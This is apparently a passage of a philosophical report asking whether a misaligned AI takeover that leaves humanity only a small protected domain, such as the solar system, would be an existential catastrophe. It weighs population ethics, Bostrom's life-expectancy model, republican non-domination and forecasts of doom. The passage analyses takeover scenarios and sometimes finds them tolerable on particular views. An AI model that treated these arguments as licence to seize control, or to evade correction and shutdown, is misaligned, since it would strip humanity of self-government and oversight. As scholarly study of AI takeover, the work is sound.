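Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many plausible moral views make an excellent future easy to reach. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A view is "easygoing" if a wide range of futures are mostly great by its standards, and "fussy" if hardly any are. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. If value is proportional to resources, a mostly great future requires humans to use most of the accessible universe in close to the best way. Views that cap the value of the whole universe are usually fussy too, because aliens also contribute to that value. Views that cap humanity's own contribution are fussy if the cap is very high.

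The remaining views put a low ceiling on the value humanity can contribute, and their implications depend on how they combine good and bad. One option is to add up all the good and bad first, then apply the ceiling to the net total. This makes great futures easy to reach, but oddly, such futures can contain almost as much suffering as happiness. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equal suffering would be no better than extinction, because the two cancel out. Adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

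Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to limit the good and the bad separately and then combine them. On this approach, a civilisation that filled the accessible universe would not count as mostly great if even one part in 10²² of what it produced was bad. They count this view as fussy, because nobody could expect a civilisation of that size to contain so little suffering.

But a small share can be acceptable even on a fussy view. If the view sets separate limits on the value of good and bad things, a well-run solar system in an otherwise lifeless cosmos does very well, because it has enough good to approach the upper limit and almost nothing bad. It could easily be better than a human civilisation spread across billions of galaxies. Their survey therefore understates how many views would make confinement to one star acceptable, provided the AI caused no suffering of its own.

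A future of any size can also lose most of its potential value by falling short in other ways. Moorhouse and MacAskill model value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 1/32 of the maximum. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

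Someone unsure which view is right might average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If all three are equally likely, the average is about 0.53, so the loss is under half. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption, because it would have required people to cut the weight they gave unbounded views to a billionth of what it was when astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was far larger than they had thought. They think there is more at stake on the unbounded view. If the gap matters more than about 14 times as much on that view as on each bounded view, the average loss exceeds 90 per cent, even though the bounded views are together twice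 as likely.

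## What if what matters is how particular people fare?

On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person, so it is no loss if people who could have lived around other stars are never born. The relevant comparison is between the lives of people in the protected domain and the lives they would otherwise have had.

The idea owes much to a defence of utilitarianism. Critics said that utilitarians must want people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be more happy than miserable. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that utilitarians want everyone who exists to be as happy as possible, and that it doesn't follow that anyone should add people. He imagines a king who tells the citizens of Fervia that their happiness is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the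 country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. A happy newborn raises the average in the same way, but the child isn't happier than it was before birth, because it didn't exist then.

Narveson concluded that a universe with people in it is not morally better, as such, than one without. He later gave up utilitarianism but kept this view. Looking back on the argument, he wrote that parents don't confer life on anyone, because until the child exists there is no one to confer it on. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit discusses a principle that also implies that more people living good lives can't be better in itself, since it would not have been worse for those people never to exist. He adds that some people find this plausible, some reject it and some are undecided.

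### Whose lives count?

People who accept the general idea still disagree about whose lives count. Presentists count only people who are alive now. Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever we do, including people not yet born. Others accept an asymmetry in which the suffering of any future person counts against an outcome but the absence of happy future people does not.

Presentism and necessitarianism give almost the same verdict on an AI takeover, because who is born depends on exactly when conception happens. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argued that you would never have been born if your parents had not conceived you when they did. Even a split-second delay would probably let a different sperm cell reach the egg, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. A takeover would change the timing of nearly every later conception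 on Earth, so apart from babies already on the way, hardly anyone born afterwards would have existed whether or not it happened. Both views therefore count the roughly eight billion people alive at the takeover and almost nobody else.

The asymmetry also covers possible people who would suffer. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* gives the example of a button that would create a man called Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years and never be happy. Pressing it is clearly wrong, even though Zeke is only a possible person. Narveson's earlier explanation was that we break a duty to prevent suffering only if somebody suffers whom we could have spared. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child cause such suffering, while a couple who decide against having a happy child leave nobody worse off than they should be. Frick's Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making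 Happy People*, also defends the asymmetry.

On this version, the verdict can depend on what the AI does elsewhere. If it creates 10²⁴ happy beings and 10²⁴ equally miserable ones, the total view counts this as neutral, but someone who counts only the misery sees an immense catastrophe. If the AI creates no conscious beings, the same reasoning favours a small human domain over a large one, because it would contain fewer miserable lives. If one human life in a million is miserable, ten billion people around one star would include 10,000 miserable lives, and the same population around each of 10²² stars would include 10²⁶. Some defenders of the asymmetry avoid this conclusion by letting happy lives offset miserable ones in the same population, while still denying that we have any reason to add happy people for their own sake.

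### What would each person have?

Nobody in the solar system would have grounds to complain of poverty. If eight billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would have about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 2,500 times what all of humanity uses now. If they divided only the sunlight that reaches Earth, each would have about 21 million watts, compared with an average of 2,400 today. Much of that light would be needed to warm the planet and feed its plants, but even a hundredth of the total would give each person nearly 90 times the present average. The uploads would have 2,400 watts each and would need no food, heating or transport.

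These shares would shrink if the population grew. At 1 per cent growth a year, humanity's energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in about 3,100 years. Even if all 10²² star systems were available at once, the same growth would use them up in about another 5,100 years. In practice, growth would have to slow much earlier, because ships can't reach new stars fast enough. People with any finite domain must eventually limit either their numbers or what each person uses.

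### Survival without control

For people alive now, a protected domain might even be better than a world without advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people, unlike his earlier work on astronomical waste. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he takes the average person to have 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

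(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

Here *x* covers only extinction. Bostrom says the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than the tolerable *x*, "plausibly as high as 100%", since a misaligned AI might well let people live. He also allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of people on average. On that guess, present people would live another 700 years on average even if a takeover were certain, provided the AI gave the survivors the same medicine.

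The model has no term for who is in charge. Loss of control could matter in it only by making life worse, through the weights Bostrom gives to quality of life before and after the launch. These weights would have to differ enormously to change the result. If half of humanity died and the rest lived for 1,400 years, the takeover would still be the better outcome in the model as long as a year in the protected domain was worth more than about 6 per cent of a year today.

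Few people would accept that bargain on behalf of everyone else. Accepting it means adding up years of life across different people, but the survivors' extra centuries do nothing for the four billion who die. Someone with a person-affecting view doesn't have to add gains and losses across people. They could say that the takeover is terrible for the dead and good for the survivors, and that the survivors' gain doesn't cancel the loss to the dead.

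The simple model also doesn't show that people should rush to build superintelligence. It compares launching the AI immediately with never launching it, but people might also wait and make it safer. When Bostrom adds this option, the best delay is often a few months or years. He draws no policy recommendation from any of his models, and he leaves for later work the perspective that includes possible future generations, which makes existential risk a central concern.

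### Long lives and growing minds

In the test cases everyone survives the takeover, so present people can lose only what a larger domain would have added to their lives. Some might have plans that need more room. Someone who has spent decades designing starships, for example, would see that work wasted. Others may care deeply about humanity spreading to other stars, even if they never expected to go. Bostrom allows that a person's interests can include the welfare of others they care about, and a preference about the distant future might count similarly. For most people, though, these disappointments would be a small part of a long and otherwise excellent life.

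Being limited to a fixed supply of energy could be a much greater loss to people who might live almost forever. It hardly matters to someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, since the Sun will shine for about another five billion years. But uploads with backup copies could have a much lower risk of death, and might live long enough to face the shortage of usable energy that Nesov predicts in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. An equal share of the accessible universe would have given each person now alive more than a trillion star systems.

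How much of a person's possible wellbeing this destroys depends on what extra years of life are worth to them. Suppose a person's possible lifespan is proportional to their resources. The table compares an equal share of the Sun with an equal share of all cosmic resources, under several assumptions about how much a person gains from extra years.

| What a person gains from more resources | Fraction of lifetime wellbeing kept with the Sun |
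|---|---|
| Nothing after about 70 good years | 100% |
| More years, but each counts 3% less than the one before | almost 100% |
| The same amount from every tenfold increase, measured from present energy use | 38% |
| More years, with mildly diminishing returns | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| More years, each worth as much as the last | 10⁻²² |

The third row uses the logarithmic scale from the previous section, and the others come from assumptions that Bostrom discusses. He calls the first the "full cup" view, on which a human life can be filled like a cup, after which more time adds nothing. He rejects it because people's reluctance to live far beyond 70 may reflect the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. Even so, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.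 This is good evidence that people don't stop valuing life at 70, but it hardly shows that they would want a trillion years.

The fourth row uses a curve from health economics on which wellbeing rises with lifespan to the power 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. That difference is enough to make people more cautious about gambling with their lives, but it barely reduces how bad it is to lose nearly all the resources in the universe. On this assumption, a person-affecting view implies, like the total view, that almost all the value is lost. However, economists estimated the curve from choices about ordinary lifespans, and it may be badly wrong for lives lasting longer than the Sun.

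The limit on growing minds is easier to overstate. Signals would take years to pass between the parts of a mind spread across several stars, so a second star would be little use to a mind that wants to think quickly. If humanity controlled the whole universe, each person now alive could have a star to think with, whereas in the solar system eight billion people would share one. By Bostrom's 2003 figures for computation, each would still have the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ human brains. It is also doubtful that a mind that grew so far would still be the person who was alive at the takeover. If it weren't, limiting its growth would take nothing from that person.

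### When extinction is a poor benchmark

Whether these losses are existential depends partly on what we compare them with. Greaves uses immediate, painless extinction as her benchmark. But if only present people matter, extinction takes away no more than the rest of their lives. If they would have lived another 40 years on average, then at α = 0.5 any event that took more than 20 years per person on average would count as an existential catastrophe. A plague that killed 60 per cent of people would count, even if the population recovered within a century and lived well for the next billion years.

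The test can fail even more badly. The ancient philosopher Epicurus held that death does not harm the person who dies, because by then that person no longer exists. If he was right, and people who would never be born don't count either, painless extinction is not bad at all. The threshold then falls to zero, and any harm, however minor, would exceed it.

Greaves accepts that people with such views need a different benchmark. She doesn't choose one, because the best replacement probably depends on why they think extinction isn't very bad. She also expects many of them to want some concept of existential catastrophe, since they could still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as one. They might, for instance, measure how much people alive today have lost of the best life available to them. The solar-system case is catastrophic by that standard only on assumptions like those in the last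 rows of the table. It is a large gain compared with the 40 years people could expect without advanced AI.

Extinction might also be very bad for reasons that have little to do with adding up wellbeing. Greaves cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler on this possibility. He has argued that much of what people value now depends on their confidence that others will live after them. A researcher looking for a cure that might take a century, for example, would have little reason to continue if humanity were about to die out. Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) makes the related argument that humanity has value for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to sustain it, not to create as many happy people as possible, just as someone who values tigers wants the species to survive but needn't want the universe full of them.

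If humanity's survival has this kind of value, extinction is again a suitable benchmark, and a lasting protected domain preserves most of what extinction would destroy. A galaxy would add little except time and safety. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so humanity could last much longer with a choice of stars than with the Sun alone. Frick's view is less reassuring if humanity survives only as a breeding population, like pandas in a reserve. Humanity's arts, sciences and capacity to change seem to be part of what is worth sustaining, and they all need people who live much as they choose. People have that freedom in daily life in the solar-system case, though whether people under an AI's power can really be free is a separate question. Narveson would reject the whole approach, because he saw no moral point in the human race existing "as such".

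### Can the view survive its objections?

The best-known objection is Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a community can use up its natural resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But the choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in the poorer future would never have existed if the community had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, using up the resources isn't worse for any of them. A person-affecting view then implies that the community did nothing wrong, which Parfit thought could not be right.

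A protected domain can raise the same problem. An AI might look after everyone now alive but let the solar system decay. After two thousand years, people would live in cramped shelters for a billion years, with lives barely worth living. None of these later people would have existed without the takeover. If one outcome can be worse than another only by being worse for someone, this future is no worse than one in which the same number of people flourish in the solar system for the same billion years. If our reason for accepting a small domain would also commit us to accepting the shelters, it gives us little comfort.

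The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the replies. A few philosophers accept the conclusion and deny that the choice was wrong. Others think an act can harm or wrong people without making them worse off than they would have been, so the people in the shelters could complain about their hardship even though they owe their existence to what caused it. Many give up the person-affecting idea and count wellbeing no matter who has it. Still others count both harm to particular people and the overall amount of wellbeing.

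On most of these replies, we can condemn the shelters without condemning the small domain, because we can hold that whoever exists should have a good life and still be neutral about how many people exist. The flourishing solar system and the decayed one contain the same number of people, but a settled universe contains vastly more. Parfit thought comparisons between different numbers of people raise the hardest questions. The non-identity problem therefore gives us a strong reason to care about the quality of future lives, but a much weaker reason to regret that more people won't exist.

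The philosopher John Broome has raised a problem for neutrality about numbers. Suppose that adding a person with a wellbeing of 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with a wellbeing of 10. The two enlarged worlds must then be equally good, yet the second is better for that person and worse for nobody. A defender of neutrality can reply that the world with the extra person is neither better nor worse than the original, nor exactly as good, much as a career in music may be neither better nor worse than one in law. This removes the contradiction but leaves many comparisons unsettled. On this view, a universe of flourishing people would be neither better nor worse than the solar system alone, nor equally good.

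The total view avoids these problems but implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any large population with excellent lives, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that every known theory in this area faces serious objections. Mathematical proofs show that no theory can satisfy all the conditions in certain sets, even though each condition seems compelling on its own. So the flaws in person-affecting views are not enough to establish that the missing galaxies matter.

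One possible compromise gives full weight to people who exist and a little to happy people who never will. If each star system could support ten billion people, confinement to one would mean about 10³² fewer people alive at any time. Even if each missing life counted for only a trillionth as much as a present one, together they would outweigh the eight billion people now alive about ten billion times over. To prevent this, the compromise would have to give each missing life less than about 10⁻²² of the weight of a present one, or cap the total weight of all the missing lives.

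## What if what matters is that humanity governs itself?

People in the solar system could live long, happy lives and still have no control over what becomes of them. On the self-determination view, that lack of control is a loss in its own right. The size of the loss depends on which of three things self-government requires. *Self-rule* means people make the laws and run affairs inside their domain. *Secure tenure* means they hold the domain by an enforceable right or by their own strength, so they don't need the AI's permission to keep it. *A say over the cosmos* means they also help decide what happens everywhere else.

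### The kindly master

In the republican tradition of political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome, secure tenure is central to freedom, so it matters even if the AI never takes anything back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains why with the example of slaves whose master means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is only the absence of interference, these slaves are fairly free, and one who learns to stay on the master's good side becomes freer still. Republicans reject both conclusions because the master could start whipping his slaves tomorrow and nobody would stop him.

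The same reasoning applies to a whole people. Suppose an empire neglects a colony so much that it rarely interferes there. The colony wins its independence, and the new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. The people face more interference than before, but it would be strange to say that independence had made them less free.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Pettit (2024) compares the options in a choice to a set of doors. Even if every door is open, a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of them at will, so people walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control and argues that it is enough for domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI, gives the example of someone who showers a bad-tempered partner with praise to avoid an outburst, which means the partner can shape what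 that person says without raising their voice.

Critics reply that republicans are really asking only for security against interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit answers that an exceptionally kind master may provide that security but is still a master. The five test cases show this disagreement unusually clearly, because people in them are completely secure against losing their domain but may still be dominated.

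If an AI leaves humanity a small domain, whether humans govern themselves there depends on why the AI never takes it back. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that an AI able to harm people if it wanted to dominates them, even if it would never want to. Humans would be like the pets of a kind owner. In a republic, he writes, the final check on a government is the people's ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. People would escape domination only if the AI could not act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence.

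Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about a gentler case, in which people give a superintelligent AI a limited role in government. He sets out six conditions for acceptable authority: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correcting or shutting down the authority, non-domination, limited scope, and resilience under stress. Central banks and courts can roughly meet these conditions because the people who oversee them can understand what they do. A superintelligence fails four. Better institutions might fix two of those failures by limiting the AI's scope and making the arrangement more resilient, but Rost sees no such fix for domination or for citizens' inability to follow the AI's reasons. The safeguards would also tend to fail together, because they all depend on the same human ability to oversee the AI.

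### Ruling as a people

Pettit's account begins with individuals, but a whole population can also lack control over its government. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit imagines a benevolent colonial government whose laws protect its subjects from one another so well that none has to fear or flatter a neighbour. The government still dominates all of them, because nothing obliges it to keep ruling well. He thinks a free people must control its own state and be safe from domination by other states.

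Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks why it was right to free the colonies. On an instrumentalist theory, it was right because the colonial powers governed them unjustly. This theory gives no reason to object to an AI that governs humans justly. Stilz prefers an associative theory, which appeals to people's interest in being "makers" who take part in shared political projects they value. An AI could run schools, courts and hospitals perfectly and still leave this interest unmet if people had no part in running them.

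These accounts can disagree about people who are content. Stilz thinks that groups persistently alienated from their political institutions have a claim to new boundaries. If everyone in the solar system liked living under the AI, it would be hard to make that claim for them. Their contentment wouldn't settle the matter for Pettit, who endorses Isaiah Berlin's argument that prisoners can't free themselves by learning to enjoy prison life. An AI that shaped people's education and entertainment could easily make them content, which is a good reason not to rely on contentment alone.

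### Four arrangements

The table applies the three requirements to four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Self-rule | Secure tenure | Say over the cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserve that the AI manages | No | No | No |
| A self-governing Earth that the AI tolerates | Yes, while the AI allows it | No | No |
| A star system that humans can defend | Yes | Yes, by strength | No |
| A 1 per cent vote in a joint government of everything | Only if the constitution protects it | Only if humans can enforce the constitution | Yes, but perhaps without effect |

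The managed reserve fails every test, whatever its size. People in a galaxy reserved for humans, but where the AI made all the decisions, would govern themselves less than people on the tolerated Earth, despite having about 10²¹ times the resources. The tolerated Earth is like the neglected colony. Its people hold elections, change their laws and make their own mistakes, but only as long as the AI permits it. People in the defended star system don't need that permission, because the AI couldn't take the system from them.

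The joint government is harder to judge, because humans' influence can be much larger or smaller than their share of the votes. If a single AI casts the other 99 per cent of the votes and a majority decides, the human vote never changes anything. Suppose instead that humans and 100 independent factions have one vote each, and each faction is equally likely to vote either way. Humans would then cast the deciding vote about 8 per cent of the time. If every decision had to be unanimous, humans could block anything. The voting rule and the number of factions can therefore matter more than whether humans have 1 or 2 per cent of the votes.

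A joint government could also protect what humans hold. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that people can be free from domination by foreign states only if all states become equally powerful or a global sovereign protects the weak from the strong. Humans couldn't match the AI's power, so they would need the sovereign. But if the AI controlled all the sovereign's forces, the constitution would protect humans only as long as the AI chose to obey it.

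It is also unclear why self-determination should include a say over the cosmos. Miller describes self-determination as a people's ability to decide its own laws and policies, free from outside domination, which doesn't require governing anyone else's territory. One argument for a wider right is the all-affected principle, which Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, defines as the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Stilz has doubts about the principle. Even if it is right, it would give humans a say in anything the AI did that might endanger the Sun, but perhaps not in how the AI arranged a galaxy they would never visit. Humans could reply that shutting them out of that galaxy is itself a decision that affects them.

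### Could humans defend a star?

Humanity might be able to defend its star system even against an AI that holds 10²² others. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that once technology is mature, distance, clouds of dust and threats to destroy resources might make star systems much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever first settled a star system might then keep it indefinitely.

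A simple model shows when this would protect a small domain. Suppose humans can hold out against an attacker with up to *k* times their resources, and let *g* be the fraction of all cosmic resources that the AI can bring to the attack. The domain is then safe if

*k* × *f* > *g*.

If *k* is 1,000, a single star system can resist the combined resources of just under 1,000 others. The AI could easily attack with more than that, unless distance kept most of its forces away. A human galaxy could resist up to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ star systems, which is still only a forty-millionth of what the AI has. Humans with 1 per cent of everything would be safe even if *k* were only 100, because the AI would have 99 times as much. A larger share can therefore make humans more secure, as can better defences or a greater distance from the AI's forces.

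The argument also assumes that the defenders have mature technology of their own. After a takeover, the AI would already be in the solar system and would have far better technology than humans. People could secure their domain only if the AI withdrew and let them build defences that it couldn't secretly disable. They couldn't trust weapons that the AI had designed for them. Threatening to destroy the Sun's resources could discourage an AI that wanted them, but it would hardly stop one that considered an armed human civilisation dangerous.

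Cosmic expansion could eventually protect people without any weapons. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group will be able to reach it. If humans held all 55 of its galaxies and the AI had left no machinery there, the AI would then be physically unable to interfere. Holding only the Milky Way would not be enough, because an AI in the neighbouring Andromeda galaxy could still reach it. The Local Group contains at most about 1.4 billionths of all cosmic resources, so a modest increase in *f* could eventually let humans keep their territory without the AI's permission. Until then, they would have to rely on the AI's restraint or their own defences.

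### Giving the universe away

Humans might also choose to keep only a small share, such as the 0.01 per cent that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Suppose people debate for a century and then decide to give the rest to digital minds. In another future, an AI takes the same 99.99 per cent by force and gives it to the same minds. The human share and the total wellbeing are the same in both futures.

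On the self-determination view, these futures are very different, because humanity makes perhaps the largest decision in its history in the first, while the AI makes that decision for humanity in the second. Giving away a fortune and being robbed of it can leave someone with the same bank balance, but only the robbery overrides the owner's will. Humanity can therefore have governed itself even if *f* is very small, provided that people had real alternatives and that the choice wasn't made by just one company or government.

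But choosing an arrangement doesn't guarantee freedom under it. In an example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads for them sooner. Bob doesn't dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses this power. Humans would also be free from domination if they gave away most of the universe but kept enough strength to defend the rest. But if they handed over all their power and could never take any of it back, they would be dominated even though they had chosen the arrangement.

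The difference between the two divisions also fades with time, at least for the people living under them. After a thousand generations, nobody in either future would have taken part in the decision, and everyone would have inherited a border they couldn't change. People in the first future could still regard the settlement as something their own civilisation had done, much as citizens today may value a constitution that others wrote centuries ago. It is hard to say how much this should count when the settlement lasts for billions of years.

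### Whose galaxies were they?

Nobody owns the other galaxies now, so it isn't obvious that an AI would wrong humanity by taking them. In the classic account of how people come to own unowned things, John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) argues that people own their labour, so they can acquire unowned land by working on it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Locke gives the example of someone who takes a long drink from a river, which doesn't injure the next drinker because plenty of water is left. An AI that took every star except the Sun would violate Locke's condition, because it wouldn't leave enough and as good for humanity.

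Read strictly, though, this proviso would also stop humans from settling everything within reach. Robert Nozick explains the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose Zoe finds nothing left to take. Yusuf, who took the last piece, broke the proviso by leaving her nothing. But the person before Yusuf left him only a piece he wasn't allowed to take, so that person broke it too. The same reasoning applies to everyone back to the first person who took anything. Since the accessible universe is finite, nobody could permanently claim any of it on this reading.

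Nozick therefore prefers a weaker reading. Taking something may deprive others of the chance to acquire it, but it breaks the proviso only if they end up worse off because they can no longer freely use what they could use before. Even then, the taker can satisfy the proviso by compensating them. At present, people can do little with other galaxies except look at them. If the AI enclosed the stars, people would lose the night sky, but centuries of extra healthy life might more than compensate them. On this reading, the AI could take almost the whole universe without wronging people now alive.

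The weaker reading still places some limits on the AI. Nozick says that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like for the water, even if theirs became the only one because all the others dried up. When the Sun dies in about five billion years, the AI would own every working star, and people in the solar system would have a strong claim to use one. Nozick also leaves open what people's situation should be compared with when deciding whether they have been made worse off. If humans would otherwise have reached the stars and used them freely, losing that future might count as making them worse off.

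Both versions are about taking things that nobody owns, whereas an AI would have to take power from people who already have it. In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, Morales-Gálvez interviews Stilz about a right of occupancy, which protects people's claims to the regions where they live, as long as they don't occupy those regions unjustly. Humans clearly have such a claim to Earth but not to galaxies where nobody has ever been, so their right to those galaxies is much more doubtful. The AI's clearest wrong would therefore be seizing control of Earth, even though the galaxies make up nearly all of the material loss.

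### Is control by an AI so different from other limits?

People already live within limits they never chose. They can't travel faster than light or stop the Sun from ageing, and nobody thinks this makes them slaves. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov points out that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail without being coerced. He thinks a superintelligence could likewise shape the world while leaving people's decisions their own.

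Pettit agrees that natural obstacles don't dominate anyone, because they limit what people can do without putting them under another agent's control. People trapped on an island by the sea are in a different position from people trapped there by a navy, because the navy's commander could let them go or invade. The AI is like the navy as long as it could change its mind. If it built an automatic barrier around the solar system and destroyed its own means of ever crossing or altering it, its control would become much more like a natural obstacle, though people would still have a grievance about how the barrier got there.

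Nesov also thinks that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent governance, whether or not a misaligned AI takes over. If he is right, and Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence dominates people, a takeover may take away less of their freedom than it seems, because they would have lost it anyway. Sparrow sees the disaster as the creation of any superintelligence that humans can't overrule, so he thinks concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to one. A takeover would be decisive for self-determination only if people could otherwise have kept an AI they could correct or shut down, or done without superintelligence.

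A further objection is that small countries can flourish beside great powers. Luxembourg has less than a ten-thousandth of the world's population and could not defeat Germany or France in a war, but nobody thinks its people have suffered a catastrophe. By Wood's standard, they may not be entirely free from domination. If their position is tolerable, perhaps a small human domain beside a vast AI civilisation would be tolerable too.

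But Luxembourg has allies, treaties and courts, and its larger neighbours have to consider how other powers would react if they attacked it. Domination comes in degrees, and because of these checks Luxembourg faces very little. The tolerated Earth would have no ally or court to turn to. Treating individuals well wouldn't necessarily make up for this. *The Domination of States* (2016) argues that dominating a state means dominating its people as a group, and that greater freedom for individuals can't justify it. Luxembourg does show that a people can govern itself with a tiny share of the world's resources, so the objection to the tolerated Earth can't be that it is small.

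### How much is self-rule worth?

Someone could accept everything Pettit says about domination and still care more about welfare. Parents have great uncontrolled power over their young children, but few people would abolish families to remove it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, adds that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope that a perfectly good God doesn't exist, since God could interfere in our lives at will. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. He thinks it would be better to have an AI that could stop them than one that could never act against human wishes, and that people should therefore want as much freedom as possible, provided that someone could still interfere when it was right to do so.

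This argument supports rule by a misaligned AI much less than rule by a good one. Luck defends domination only by an agent that interferes for the right reasons, and he isn't confident that even a friendly AI would be one. An AI that took the universe for its own purposes and spared humans out of slight concern is even less likely to be one. The comparison with children is also limited, because parents usually expect to give up their power as their children grow, whereas people in the protected domains would never become independent.

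Even so, the objection affects whether a loss of self-rule is large enough to be existential. Suppose that self-rule makes up a fraction *s* of the value of a good future, welfare makes up the rest, and the two add together. An AI-managed reserve with perfect welfare but no self-rule then loses a fraction *s* of the value. At a loss threshold (α) of 0.5, this is an existential catastrophe only if self-rule is worth more than all the welfare. At 0.9, self-rule would have to be worth more than nine times as much as the welfare. Most people who value both would probably not value self-rule that highly.

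The result changes if welfare and self-rule multiply, as the components of a good future do in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model. The reserve is then worth nothing, however happy its inhabitants are, because they have no self-rule. The tolerated Earth keeps some value because it has some self-rule. If its people have perfect welfare but only half of full self-determination, they lose half the value. That loss is right at the lower threshold and well short of the higher one.

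## How does the verdict change forecasts and choices?

Two people who expect the same future can report very different chances of existential catastrophe if one counts a small share as a catastrophe and the other doesn't. Nesov puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment (keeping only a tiny sliver of the universe) at 90 to 95 per cent, and above 95 per cent if anyone builds a superintelligence by 2050. He puts the chance of literal extinction, on the present course of AI development, at 10 to 30 per cent. His "probability of doom", as people often call such a forecast, is therefore at least three times as high if a small share counts as doom than if only extinction does (90 per cent against 30), and perhaps more than nine times as high (95 against 10).

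Nesov thinks humanity will most likely survive with very little, and he puts the chance of this at between 60 and 85 per cent. Someone who heard only the higher figure, which includes this outcome, might think he expects everyone to die.

Nesov points out that people can describe keeping a small share as good news, because humanity survives, or as a disaster, because humanity is doomed to a sliver. He suspects that both wishes and doubts can lead people to overestimate the probability of this middle outcome. People who want to believe in survival may become too confident that AIs will spare humanity, and people who doubt that AIs would share the universe may give too little probability to a large share. As an exercise, he suggests forecasting as if the small share were impossible. Anyone hoping for survival then has to hope for a large share, and anyone who doubts that AIs would share has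 to expect extinction.

### What do forecasters count?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity within a few thousand years. Their definition of destruction covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. It excludes cases in which AIs have political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. By this definition, humanity survives in the solar-system case.

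"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, humanity might ban it, the AIs' goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.01 per cent.

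An AI that took the universe but spared people out of slight concern would count here as one whose goals keep it from destroying humanity. Suppose nine in ten of the AIs that spare humanity would leave it only a small share. If we counted those cases as doom, the chance that the AIs' goals save us would fall from 50 to 5 per cent. With the other chances unchanged, the estimated chance of doom would rise from 6.25 to about 12 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5). Cappelen and colleagues say that readers can substitute their own terms, and that a stricter notion of doom makes doom less probable.

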